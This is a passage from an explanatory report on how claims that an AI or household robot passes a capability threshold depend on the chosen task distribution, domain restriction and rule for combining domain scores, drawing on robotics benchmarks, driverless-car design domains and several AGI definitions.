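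Larchenko and colleagues came ninth in 2026, completing 27.3% of tasks in full. Their overall score, which gives partial credit, was 44.6%. On the 14 tasks they assigned to GPT-6 Astra, it averaged 64% on this partial-credit score, compared with 11% for the model they had trained for the challenge. This suggests that some of the low scores come from poor planning, which a more capable general model can partly fix.

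If each starting condition counts as a setting, 27.3% is too low to meet an 80/80 threshold in either order, which requires a pooled rate of at least 64%. Even a much higher score would leave doubts about performance in unfamiliar homes, because developers receive 200 demonstrations of each task, which makes the tasks familiar, and randomised starting conditions are closer to a new layout than to a new building. The ten-home simulated test by ElMallah and colleagues has a more suitable design, but Gemma scored 42% on it, which is also too low.

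Other results from 2026 support this. In September, GPT-6 Astra ranked first among the systems that *An Unexpected Robot Policy* compared on the simulated RoboDojo benchmark, with an average success rate of 22.5%. It did much better on tasks that test generalisation (30.5%) than on long tasks (8.3%), while a specialised robot model scored 32.3% on the long tasks. Two systems with similar averages could therefore suit very different lists of chores.

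*Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies* reports a higher figure for a real arm on ten tabletop tasks. The π0.5 model alone fully succeeded in 28% of trials. When the researchers steered its movements during the task without retraining it, the rate rose to 67%. That is just above the 64% minimum, so the average alone can't rule out an 80/80 pass across layouts. But the researchers ran only 45 steered trials, and the person who scored them knew which method the robot was using.

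### Driverless cars and the operational design domain

Makers of driverless cars call the conditions in which a system is meant to work its *operational design domain*. The domain can specify areas, types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. For example, a driverless taxi's domain might be the streets of one city, at speeds below 45 miles per hour, except in snow.

The engineering body SAE International uses this idea in its scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within its domain and brings itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong, without relying on a person to take over. A Level 5 car does the same on any road and in any conditions that a typical human driver could reasonably manage. It may still stop in a blizzard that would also stop a person.

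Level 4 and Level 5 driving automation differ in the population of settings they cover. A shuttle that follows one loop around a campus and a taxi that covers ten cities can both be Level 4, although the taxi can do far more. The level also describes what the maker designed the car to do, so it isn't a test score. Someone who hears only "Level 4" knows that the car needs no driver in some settings, but not which settings those are.

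Restricting the domain can bring an announcement forward by years. In a country where half the homes are flats and half are cluttered houses, a robot that passes in 90% of the flats and 50% of the houses passes in 70% of all homes. If its pass rate in houses rises by five percentage points a year and nothing else changes, it needs four years to reach 80% overall. If its maker defines the domain as flats, it has already met the 80% threshold.

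Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, followed this route. In October 2020 it opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area, which has wide roads and little rain, and it later expanded to other cities. A definition that required driverless cars to work in most cities would have put the milestone much later. Waymo also maps its service areas in detail in advance, so its cars aren't in unfamiliar places in Wang's sense. Mapping a city is worthwhile because one map serves a huge number of trips. A map of a home serves only one household, so it is more important for a household robot to work without advance mapping.

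A restricted domain is arguably honest, because it tells customers where the product works and gives inspectors a definite set of conditions to check. It also affects what the machine does, since a Level 4 car has to recognise the edge of its domain and stop safely. Similarly, a household robot that is designed not to work near stairs is safer than one that tries to use them and falls.

The objection is that headlines tend to omit the restriction. People who live hundreds of miles from the nearest driverless car read that "driverless cars are here." A company can also draw the boundary after seeing the results. If it tests a robot in ten types of home and limits the domain to the types in which the robot passed, success is guaranteed. The homes it leaves out may belong to the people who need the robot most, such as older people in cluttered houses with stairs.

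Research papers have boundaries of this kind too. In the towel-folding test, the towel lay within the arm's reach, at an angle of no more than 15 degrees to the table's edge, and somebody had already folded it several times. The 87.5% success rate applies to towels in that position, not to a heap of laundry. The paper states these conditions, so it isn't misleading, but a reader who sees only the percentage could easily miss them.

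A restricted claim is much easier to trust if the company fixes the domain before the test and says how much of the full population it covers. For example, if a company reports that its robot can do 80% of chores in 90% of flats, and that flats are half of all homes, a reader can work out that the robot has met the standard in 45% of all homes and that its performance in homes other than flats is still unknown.

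## Dependence of the threshold on the chosen distribution

The same robot can be above or below an 80% threshold depending on how much weight each chore or home gets. A *distribution* is a set of weights, one for each task or case, that add up to 100%. Some researchers argue that there is no fact about whether a system has crossed the threshold until someone chooses a distribution.

### The argument that every threshold is relative

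The argument runs as follows.

1. *Success varies.* Every real system succeeds in some cases and fails in others.
2. *A share needs weights.* The success share is the total weight of the cases in which the system succeeds. Moving weight towards the successes can bring the share close to 100%, and moving it towards the failures can bring it close to zero.
3. *No weights are privileged.* Neither the system nor mathematics singles out one distribution as correct.
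4. *The verdict is therefore relative.* The system is above the bar on some distributions and below it on others, so "it can do 80% of tasks" is neither true nor false until someone names one.

The main disagreement is about whether any choice of weights is better justified than the others. It's hard to dispute that a share needs weights or that success varies across tasks and settings. A system that succeeded everywhere, or nowhere, would have the same share on any distribution.

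Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the argument a formal version. AGI becomes a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance, and a budget for resources such as computing time. The system must meet nine conditions, and the one closest to an 80% threshold is *breadth*:

Pr(performance on a task ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ,

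where the task is a random draw from the distribution, θ is the passing mark and δ is the share of failures allowed. Setting δ to 20% gives "80% of tasks".

Majumdar proves that the same system can count as AGI on one task distribution and not on another. The proof takes one task the system does well and one it does badly, then puts all the weight on one or the other. This is sufficient for the breadth condition, but some other conditions require improvement from experience or tools, which a high score on a single task doesn't establish. Nobody would call a system general because it can do one task, so the theorem shows only that the weights matter, and not how much the result can vary across *reasonable* weights.

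Majumdar also concludes that AGI forecasts lack formal meaning if they don't specify a distribution. That is a fair complaint about many forecasts, but forecasters can easily fix the problem by naming the tasks and their weights.

### The search for neutral weights

Giving every conceivable world equal weight makes learning worthless, even though equal weights look neutral. Suppose a robot has found the plates in either the left or the right cupboard in each of three homes, and must guess for a fourth. There are 16 patterns of left and right across four homes, all with equal weight. Whatever the robot saw in the first three homes, two patterns remain, one with the plates on the left in the fourth home and one with them on the right. Every rule for guessing is therefore right in 8 of the 16 patterns, including a rule that always picks the opposite of what the robot has seen most often.

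The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997, generalise this. In the version for learning that Majumdar uses, all learning methods have the same expected error when every possible pattern is weighted equally. Real kitchens are more regular than equal weighting implies, but deciding which regularities to expect means choosing a distribution.

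Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a more principled choice in 2007, which gives simpler worlds more weight. Their measure of *universal intelligence* is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν).

Here π is the system's way of choosing actions, and an environment ν is roughly a task and its setting. V is the reward the system can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth. The sum covers every environment that a program can describe, so nobody has to pick a list of tasks.

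Someone has to choose a programming language, or in theoretical terms a *universal Turing machine*, because a description that is short in one language may be long in another. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction because, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. It matters more for weights, because each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so 20 extra bits divide the weight by about a million.

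Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of distribution can change the score. In one of their environments, one first action brings the full reward forever and the other brings none. They choose a machine that puts 99.9% of the weight on this environment, so every system scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, depending only on its first action. They also prove that for any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Even AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on its own machine, can score almost zero on another.

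These machines can be criticised as rigged, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but it is difficult to find a rule that excludes them. One candidate rule is that natural machines should be able to simulate each other with short programs. The machine that favours a chosen behaviour needs only 10 extra bits to simulate an ordinary one when the tolerance in the proof is set at 0.001. The program for the reverse direction is also fairly short if the favoured behaviour is simple, such as doing nothing. Any such rule also needs a reference machine for comparison, and that machine must itself be chosen. A 2010 attempt to find a natural machine by averaging over machines that simulate one another failed because the average does not converge.

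Simplicity therefore doesn't provide neutral weights, and no other purely mathematical candidate has done better. This supports the premise that there is no mathematical reason to prefer one distribution over another, but some distributions may still be better than others for a given purpose.

### How far a small change in weights can move the verdict

*Total variation distance* measures how far apart two distributions are. It is the largest difference between the weights they give to any one group of tasks:

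d(μ, ν) = max over groups A of |μ(A) − ν(A)|.

The distance between two distributions over a list of tasks is the amount of weight that has to move to turn one into the other. Moving five percentage points from making beds to washing dishes gives a distance of 5%.

If a shift in the task distribution changes the share of any group of tasks by at most d, it also changes a system's success rate by at most d, because the tasks the system can do are one such group. A small shift can therefore change the result only for a system near the threshold. With an 80% threshold, a system that succeeds on 95% of tasks still passes unless the shift is larger than 15 percentage points, while a system at 81% can fail after a shift of just over one point.

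Majumdar makes the stronger claim that arbitrarily small shifts can destroy the property. The proof for breadth moves weight onto a task the system fails, but it works only if that weight is greater than δ, the allowed share of failures. With an 80% bar, the shift must exceed 20 percentage points, which is not small. The claim is closer to the truth for strict bars. With a 99.9% bar, a shift of just over 0.1 percentage points is enough to fail any system that can't do at least one of the tasks.

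Another of Majumdar's nine conditions really is fragile. It requires the system's confidence to match its success rate at every level of confidence. Suppose a system reports 97% confidence on only 0.1% of tasks, by weight, and succeeds at all of them. If another 0.1% of the weight moves to tasks on which it is equally confident but always fails, its success rate at that level drops to 50%. Such a small shift has a large effect because the tasks at that confidence level carry so little weight.

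#### Joint thresholds

A joint threshold is also more sensitive than a simple share to small changes in task weights. On the settings-first reading, if a robot can do the same 81 of 100 equally weighted chores in every home, all homes pass, which seems well above the 80% of homes required. But if two points of weight move from chores the robot can do to chores it can't, every home drops to 79% and fails. The share of passing homes falls from 100% to zero, although the pooled rate falls by only two points.

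The drop is so large because the robot fails at the same chores in every home. If its failures varied from home to home, moving two points from dishwashing to mopping would lower its score only in homes where it can wash dishes but can't mop. If it can do each chore in 81% of homes and the failures are unrelated, those homes make up 0.81 × 0.19, or about 15%, of the total. The robot would still pass in the other 85%, so it would still meet the threshold.

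Changing the weights on *homes* has a more limited effect on this reading, because a shift of d changes the share of passing homes by at most d. On the tasks-first reading the roles are reversed, and small changes in the weights on homes can cause the sudden drop.

A small change in task weights can determine whether real results meet a threshold. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* tested a robot arm on four tasks in eight new places. With equal task weights, only five places reached 80%. Two of the other three fell short only on folding towels. Reducing the weight of towel folding from 25% to 20%, and dividing the difference among the other three tasks, brings both places to exactly 80%. Seven of the eight places then pass, so the results meet an 80/80 threshold settings-first.

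Testers can show how close a result is to such a reversal by publishing the shares of homes that reach 75%, 80% and 85% of chores. After any five-point shift in task weights, the share of homes that reach 80% must lie between the shares that originally reached 85% and 75%.

### Undecidability and sampling

Majumdar also proves that no computer program can correctly determine, for every system, whether it is AGI by reading its code. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, a result about what programs can determine about other programs. For example, a household robot's program might first search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and start the chores only if it finds one. To determine whether the robot will ever do the chores, a checker would have to determine whether the search ends, and no method can do that for all programs.

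The time limit in Majumdar's own definition weakens this result. Rice's theorem concerns programs that may run forever. If the robot has an hour for each chore, a tester can stop it after an hour and record a failure if the chore is unfinished. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit on each, the tester gets an answer for every possible robot without understanding its code.

Even without these limits, the theorem rules out only a perfect checker for all systems, so a tester can still estimate one system's share with a small, stated chance of error. If the tester draws 1,000 tasks at random from the chosen distribution and the system attempts each once, the chance that the measured share is wrong by five percentage points or more is at most 1.4%. This holds however complicated the system is.

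A result in Majumdar's paper supports estimating a system's average from a sample of tasks. If the system has learned from the n tasks used to score it, the expected gap between its score and its true average is at most √(2I/n), where I measures how much information about those tasks it has absorbed. When I is 5 nats (about seven bits) and n is 1,000, the bound is 10 percentage points. If the tester keeps the tasks secret, both I and the expected gap are zero.

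Majumdar argues separately that no finite record of tests can settle the question for every distribution. This is true of borderline cases, since a test of 1,000 tasks can't distinguish a true share of 80.0% from one of 79.9%, but it can easily distinguish 95% from 80%. The paper's conclusion about self-improvement is also too strong. An AI system that designs its own successor can't have a perfect test of whether the successor is general, but it could try the successor on a sample of tasks, as human developers do.

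### Human interests and sets of distributions

One reply to the relativity argument is that people don't care about most computable tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, uses Legg and Hutter's measure as a guide to what general intelligence means. It suggests that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict restriction would exclude all other tasks, but would lose many of the guarantees that AIXI is optimal. A softer one would give those tasks less weight, for instance through the choice of universal machine. On this view, the dependence on the machine is partly useful, because it lets people weight tasks according to their priorities.

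The restriction excludes rigged environments, but it doesn't determine the weights. Cooking and tidying are both of human interest, yet the invented household robot scored 85% when chores were weighted by frequency and 60% when they were weighted by hours. A more specific purpose narrows the choice much further. For an owner deciding whether to buy the robot, the natural weights are based on the chores that owner wants done. The claim that no weights are privileged is plausible for generality in the abstract, but much less plausible once the purpose is specified.

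Genewein and colleagues also don't need a precise threshold. They use "AGI" for a system at about the median human level on most cognitive tasks, and "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. These levels are so far apart that moderate changes in the weights shouldn't cause one to be mistaken for the other. This works for a broad discussion of the future, but a contract or safety policy that sets a single bar can't rely on such a gap.

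People who disagree about weights could instead require a pass under every distribution in a stated set. Majumdar allows for this and shows that if the set contains all distributions, the lowest average performance is the performance on the worst task. "80% of tasks on any distribution" would then require passing every task, so the set has to be narrower.

A natural choice is every distribution within, say, five points of an agreed starting list. A robot that does 85% of chores in 85% of homes on that list is certain to pass settings-first at 80/80, even if the weights on chores and homes both shift by up to five points. The extra five points allow for disagreement about the weights.

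Another option is to use a few named distributions, such as weights by count, frequency, hours and cost. A system that passes a simple-share threshold under each of these also passes under any mixture of them, but this isn't guaranteed for a joint threshold. For example, the threshold might be 80% of chores in 80% of homes. In a group of 100 homes, a robot does 80% of kitchen chores in homes 1 to 80, 80% of cleaning chores in homes 21 to 100, and nothing else. It passes if only kitchen chores count or if only cleaning chores count. If each counts for half, it fails, because it does 80% of chores only in the 60 homes where it can do both kinds.

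A stated set of distributions is still a choice, and a critic can always propose a distribution outside it. But two people who would never agree on a single distribution may well agree on a set that includes both of their preferred ones.

### Whether abilities rise together

The choice of distribution would matter less if systems that are better at one kind of task were nearly always better at the rest. Evidence from AI models offers some support for this. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and still 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

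Other researchers have used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain a pattern of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, studied 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, using scores from July 2026. The main component accounted for 79.4% of the variation, and every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tool use didn't form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had fixed in advance.

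Part of this pattern reflects progress over time. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart produces high correlations, because newer models are better at almost everything. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of the fall is very uncertain. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in an earlier collection of results appeared to be a proxy for model size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in that collection from 0.64 to 0.48.

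Whether this is a problem depends on the use. Someone forecasting when AI will cross a threshold needs the shared trend, because they want to know whether abilities improve together over time. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month needs the differences that remain after the trend is removed.

There is also some evidence of a second dimension. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a borderline one, named after Anthropic's Claude models, that combines strength at tasks requiring a series of actions with weakness at vision and mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places all models on a single scale. It acknowledges that one number can't fully describe their abilities, but finds that it predicts most benchmark scores well. Using linear prediction methods, Zhu found that several factors explained 80.8% of the variation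 in the work-related benchmarks, compared with 77.1% for one average. The average predicted better when Zhu used methods based on decision trees.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the common factor is weakening. On four older benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length began to appear. The comparison uses eight models from the earlier period and four from the later one, so it is little more than a reason to check newer data.

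Even small departures from a single scale of capability can change which model is ahead. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trails it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. People who weight programming heavily would put Claude Fable 5.1 ahead.

A common factor is also weaker evidence about thresholds than about rankings, because scores on two benchmarks can be perfectly correlated even when one set is much higher. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 70% and 90% on office tasks, and 10%, 30% and 50% on design projects. The scores are perfectly correlated, but the best model passes an 80% threshold only on the office tasks. If both scores rise by 20 points a year, they reach the threshold two years apart. The gap between real benchmarks can be even wider.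 GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

All these correlations come from tasks that somebody chose to turn into a benchmark. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks are often limited to work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for them. A distribution that gives substantial weight to managing a client or settling a dispute between colleagues could therefore produce a very different result, even if the existing benchmarks agree closely.

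## Averages, minimums and passing marks across ability domains

Some definitions of AGI grade a system from 0% to 100% in each of several *domains* of ability, such as mathematics, memory or vision. The rule for combining these grades determines whether excellence in one domain can make up for failure in another. On one well-known set of grades, OpenAI's GPT-5 is more than halfway to AGI under one rule but close to 0% under another.

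### Five ways to combine scores

Suppose two systems are graded in four domains. One scores 100% in writing, mathematics and vision but 20% in memory. The other scores 70% in all four.

| Rule | Calculation | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | add the n scores and divide by n | 80% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | multiply the n scores and take the nth root | 67% | 70% |
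| Harmonic mean | divide n by the sum of 1/score | 50% | 70% |
| Minimum | take the lowest score | 20% | 70% |
| Count | count the domains at 80% or more | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The uneven system wins on the arithmetic mean and the count, and the even system wins on the other three.

A rule is *compensatory* if strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. The arithmetic mean is fully compensatory, because ten points gained in writing offset ten points lost in memory. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so a fall from 20% to 10% lowers the score as much as a fall from 100% to 50%, and a zero in any domain makes the whole score zero. The harmonic mean penalizes low scores more heavily. A system with 100% in nine domains and 5% in a tenth has an arithmetic mean of 90.5%, a geometric mean of 74% and a harmonic mean of 34%. The minimum is *non-compensatory*, since only the weakest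 domain counts.

A count is harder to classify. Extra marks in a domain that already passes add nothing, and a domain at 0% counts the same as one at 79%. But if the bar is "at least 80% of domains", passing one domain can still make up for failing another. This is the settings-first form again, with domains in place of settings. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) defines superintelligence partly by such a count, the share of ability families in which a system beats expert teams by a set statistical margin. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) allows no compensation between families. A system reaches a level only if it clears a separate threshold in every family, and its score for each family is its lowest result on any set of tests in that family.

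### Ten equally weighted domains

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains, each worth 10 points, and adds up the points. A system that scores all 100 counts as AGI. The table converts the paper's results into the share of full marks in each domain.

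| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Arithmetic mean** | **27%** | **57%** |

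The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it from more than a century of factor analysis of test results, and most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test underlying abilities because a system can sometimes complete a complicated task with a workaround that hides a missing ability. They weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, and accept that other weights could be reasonable.

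The definition leaves out physical skills and touch. It also leaves out specialised professional knowledge, so the score isn't meant to predict which jobs AI could take over. Social skills have no domain of their own, though some are included in other domains (working out what another person believes comes under reasoning). The theory itself may leave another gap, because factor analysis finds how people differ and so could miss an ability that nearly everyone has to the same degree, even if machines lack it.

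The 57% score is also out of date as a description of AI. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guessed that the later GPT-5.4 would do better when set up to work as an agent, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100% in every domain.

At 100% the choice of rule makes no difference, because an average of 100% requires full marks in every domain. The choice matters for partial scores and for lower thresholds. A system could average 90% with a zero in one domain, or 80% with zeros in two. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system at 90% overall with no long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine held back by its weakest part, an analogy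 that suits the minimum better than the average they report.

### Fourati's reanalysis

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system shouldn't count as general if it fails completely at something essential. The proposed measure uses a family of averages that includes most of the rules above:

M(p) = (average of s^p over all domains)^(1/p),

where s is a domain's score and p sets how much compensation the rule allows. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula doesn't work at p = 0, but it approaches the geometric mean there, and it approaches the minimum as p becomes very negative. Fourati's combined score is the average value of M(p) as p runs from −1 to 1. Fourati considers the minimum too crude for this purpose because it changes only when the weakest domain improves.

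The first column of results below is Fourati's. The other two are recalculations from the table of ten domains.

| Rule | GPT-5, as Fourati reports it | GPT-5, zero replaced by 1% | GPT-5, without memory storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 57% | 63% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% | 58% |
| Harmonic mean | about 0% | 9% | 53% |
| Combined score | 24% | 36% | 58% |

(Fourati's arithmetic mean is a point higher than the ten published scores give.)

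GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which would make the geometric mean zero and leave the harmonic mean undefined. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a floor of one in a million. With a floor of 1% instead, the geometric mean of the same ten scores rises from 16% to 39%. Each tenfold increase in the floor multiplies this mean by about 1.26.

Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. By that standard, a floor of one in a million is far too low. Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points, ten to a domain, so the smallest score above zero is 10% of a domain. If GPT-5 had earned just one point for memory storage, its arithmetic mean would have risen from 57% to 58%, its geometric mean from about 15% to 49%, and its harmonic mean from about 0% to 37%.

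Nearly all of the fall from 58% to 0% therefore comes from one zero and how the rule treats it. Over the other nine domains, the three means are only ten points apart. Fourati's own simulation of a future model supports this, since raising memory storage alone from 0% to 30% increases the combined score substantially. On the published scores, the same change would bring it to about 54%. The combined score of 24% mostly reflects GPT-5's lack of long-term memory storage, which the profile already shows.

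A count depends just as much on its passing mark. GPT-5 reaches 80% in three of the ten domains, 60% in five and 40% in eight. It has mastered "most" domains only if the passing mark is 40% or less.

GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain, so none of these rules can put GPT-4 ahead. The choice of rule does affect how far along the scale each model appears to be, and therefore when a later model would cross a fixed threshold.

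#### Compensation inside a domain

Fourati's combined score limits how far a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another, but it still allows this within a domain. GPT-5 scores 70% for reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. Using the geometric mean within the domain as well, with Fourati's floor and the original weights, lowers reasoning to 19%. The same change lowers auditory processing from 60% to 1.4%, because full marks for recognising speech no longer make up for zeros for rhythm and music.

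The score therefore depends on how the domains are divided as well as on the rule. Suppose Hendrycks and colleagues had treated memory storage and memory retrieval as one domain worth 20 points. GPT-5 would have scored 20% in that domain. Its arithmetic mean would have stayed at 57%, and its geometric mean would have been 49%, with no floor needed. A developer who wanted a high score under a strict rule could merge its worst domain with a better one.

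#### The comparison with other benchmarks

Fourati offers some outside evidence for the combined score. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, which is closer to GPT-5's combined score of 24% than to its average of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Extra Hard, close to its combined score of 7%. This is weak support, since there is no reason the share of hard puzzles a model solves should match how close it is to AGI. With a 1% floor, GPT-5's combined score would be 36% and the match would be much worse.

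Fourati also applied the method to the results of four other models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, on 17 existing benchmarks. Models with similar averages were much easier to tell apart by their combined scores. But the benchmarks don't correspond to the ten domains, so these results can't be used to update the 57%.

### Levels of AGI and the share behind "most"

Google DeepMind researchers Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) instead compared AI with people task by task in *Position: Levels of AGI*. They rate a system on *performance* (how well it does a task) and *generality* (how wide a range of tasks it can do at that standard). They define five levels of performance above Level 0, which means no AI.

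| Level | Performance on a task |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | better than everyone |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing compares the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is an exceptional narrow AI, while a "Competent AGI" reaches the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. A September 2025 revision renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the original conclusion that the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging AGI and that no public system had reached Competent AGI.

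Todd reached the same conclusion after the release of GPT-5.3, writing that models were already superhuman at recalling information and expert at coding tasks lasting several hours. They were worse than almost everyone at managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating visually and dealing with people trying to cheat them. Some of this has probably changed, since models could finish some software tasks of about a working week in METR's tests later in 2026.

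A general system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks, so its level depends on what share counts as "most". Suppose a system is Emerging on 10% of tasks, Competent on 25%, Expert on 45% and Exceptional on 20%. It is at least Expert on 65% of tasks and at least Competent on 90%.

| Required share of tasks | Level of the system |
|---|---|
| more than 50% | Expert AGI |
| 80% | Competent AGI |
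| 95% | Emerging AGI |

Morris and colleagues don't choose a number. They expect it to be "a very high percentage" but probably not 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. In the same discussion, they say that for practical purposes a system has reached a level if it passes "the majority" of a suitable benchmark, but a majority can be as low as 51%, which is not very high. They also say that a tester can show a system isn't AGI by finding tasks that people can typically do and it can't, which, taken literally, comes close to requiring 100%.

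Thresholds defined as a share of tasks also leave open whether some tasks should be compulsory, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. This question matters as much as the percentage. Compulsory tasks would make the rule partly non-compensatory, so a system that did 95% of tasks but could never learn anything new would fail.

Later work has repeated the wording without specifying a number. Genewein and colleagues equate their "AGI" with Competent AGI and keep the word "most", but they drop "skilled", which considerably lowers the threshold for specialised work.

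#### Degrees of generality

Morris and colleagues grade performance finely but classify systems only as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) argue in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that generality comes in degrees, and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose six levels of generality.

| Level | What the system can do |
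|---|---|
| G.0 | nothing in any domain |
| G.1 | one specific task |
| G.2 | a group of closely related tasks |
| G.3 | tasks in several domains that need different abilities |
| G.4 | tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains |
| G.5 | all human cognitive tasks in all domains |

AlphaGo is at G.1 and a Waymo driverless car is at G.2. These levels improve on a single line between narrow and general, but the upper ones are very wide. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools are both at G.3, although Sonnet could operate a computer and ChatGPT-3.5 could only chat. A system that works in 51% of domains and one that works in 99% would both be at G.4. G.4 needs both a share of domains and a passing mark within each domain, but it gives only a rough share and doesn't define how well a system must perform to "successfully operate" in a domain.

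Kasirzadeh and Gabriel publish a profile of an agent's generality, autonomy, goal complexity and effect on its surroundings, without combining the four. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) do the same for mental abilities in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Their framework, which shares several authors with Levels of AGI, has ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition. For each faculty, it gives the percentage of people a system outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. It has no rule for combining the ten into a total score.

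### When strength in one domain can fill a gap in another

*The case for compensation* starts with the fact that people have gaps too. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median in even one faculty has significant weaknesses. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to rise together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5 and scores followed bell curves, only one person in eleven would be. A rule requiring an above-median score in every faculty would therefore fail most of the people used as the standard.

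People also find ways around their weaknesses. A manager who is bad at arithmetic uses a spreadsheet, and a company hires an accountant instead of teaching everyone to do the accounts. AI systems can do much the same with a search engine, a file of notes or a second model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. But a memory test may then measure only how well the system searches the internet. They say the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools.

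*Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) points out that people also compensate by noticing that something is going wrong and changing what they do. A student who gets a bad mark halfway through a course, for example, can work harder. In a chess endgame, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code seemed to lack this ability even though it had feedback and tools. If that is right, some AI systems will get less out of their strengths than a person with the same profile would. Burnell and colleagues include this kind of self-monitoring as a faculty called metacognition, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't give it a separate domain.

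The argument against letting strong abilities offset weak ones is that most jobs need several abilities at once. Suppose each job needs three of ten abilities, and every combination is equally common. A system missing one ability can't do the 30% of jobs that need it, and a system missing two can't do 53%. If the second system is perfect at the other eight abilities, it averages 80% but can do fewer than half the jobs.

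Hendrycks and colleagues call workarounds "capability contortions". Their main example is giving a model an enormous amount of text to read each time because it can't remember last week. They argue that this is inefficient and fails when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context. METR's week-long software tasks suggest that the problem is at least less severe than it was in 2025, though work that takes a person a week may not require a model to remember a week of events.

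Gaps also cause more problems when users can't tell where they are. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI abilities as "jagged", meaning leading systems can excel at difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system with a very good average can still be hard to use productively if its reliability varies in ways people can't predict. For example, employers can plan around a system's lack of memory if they know about it, but they have to check everything if they know only that the system scored 80%.

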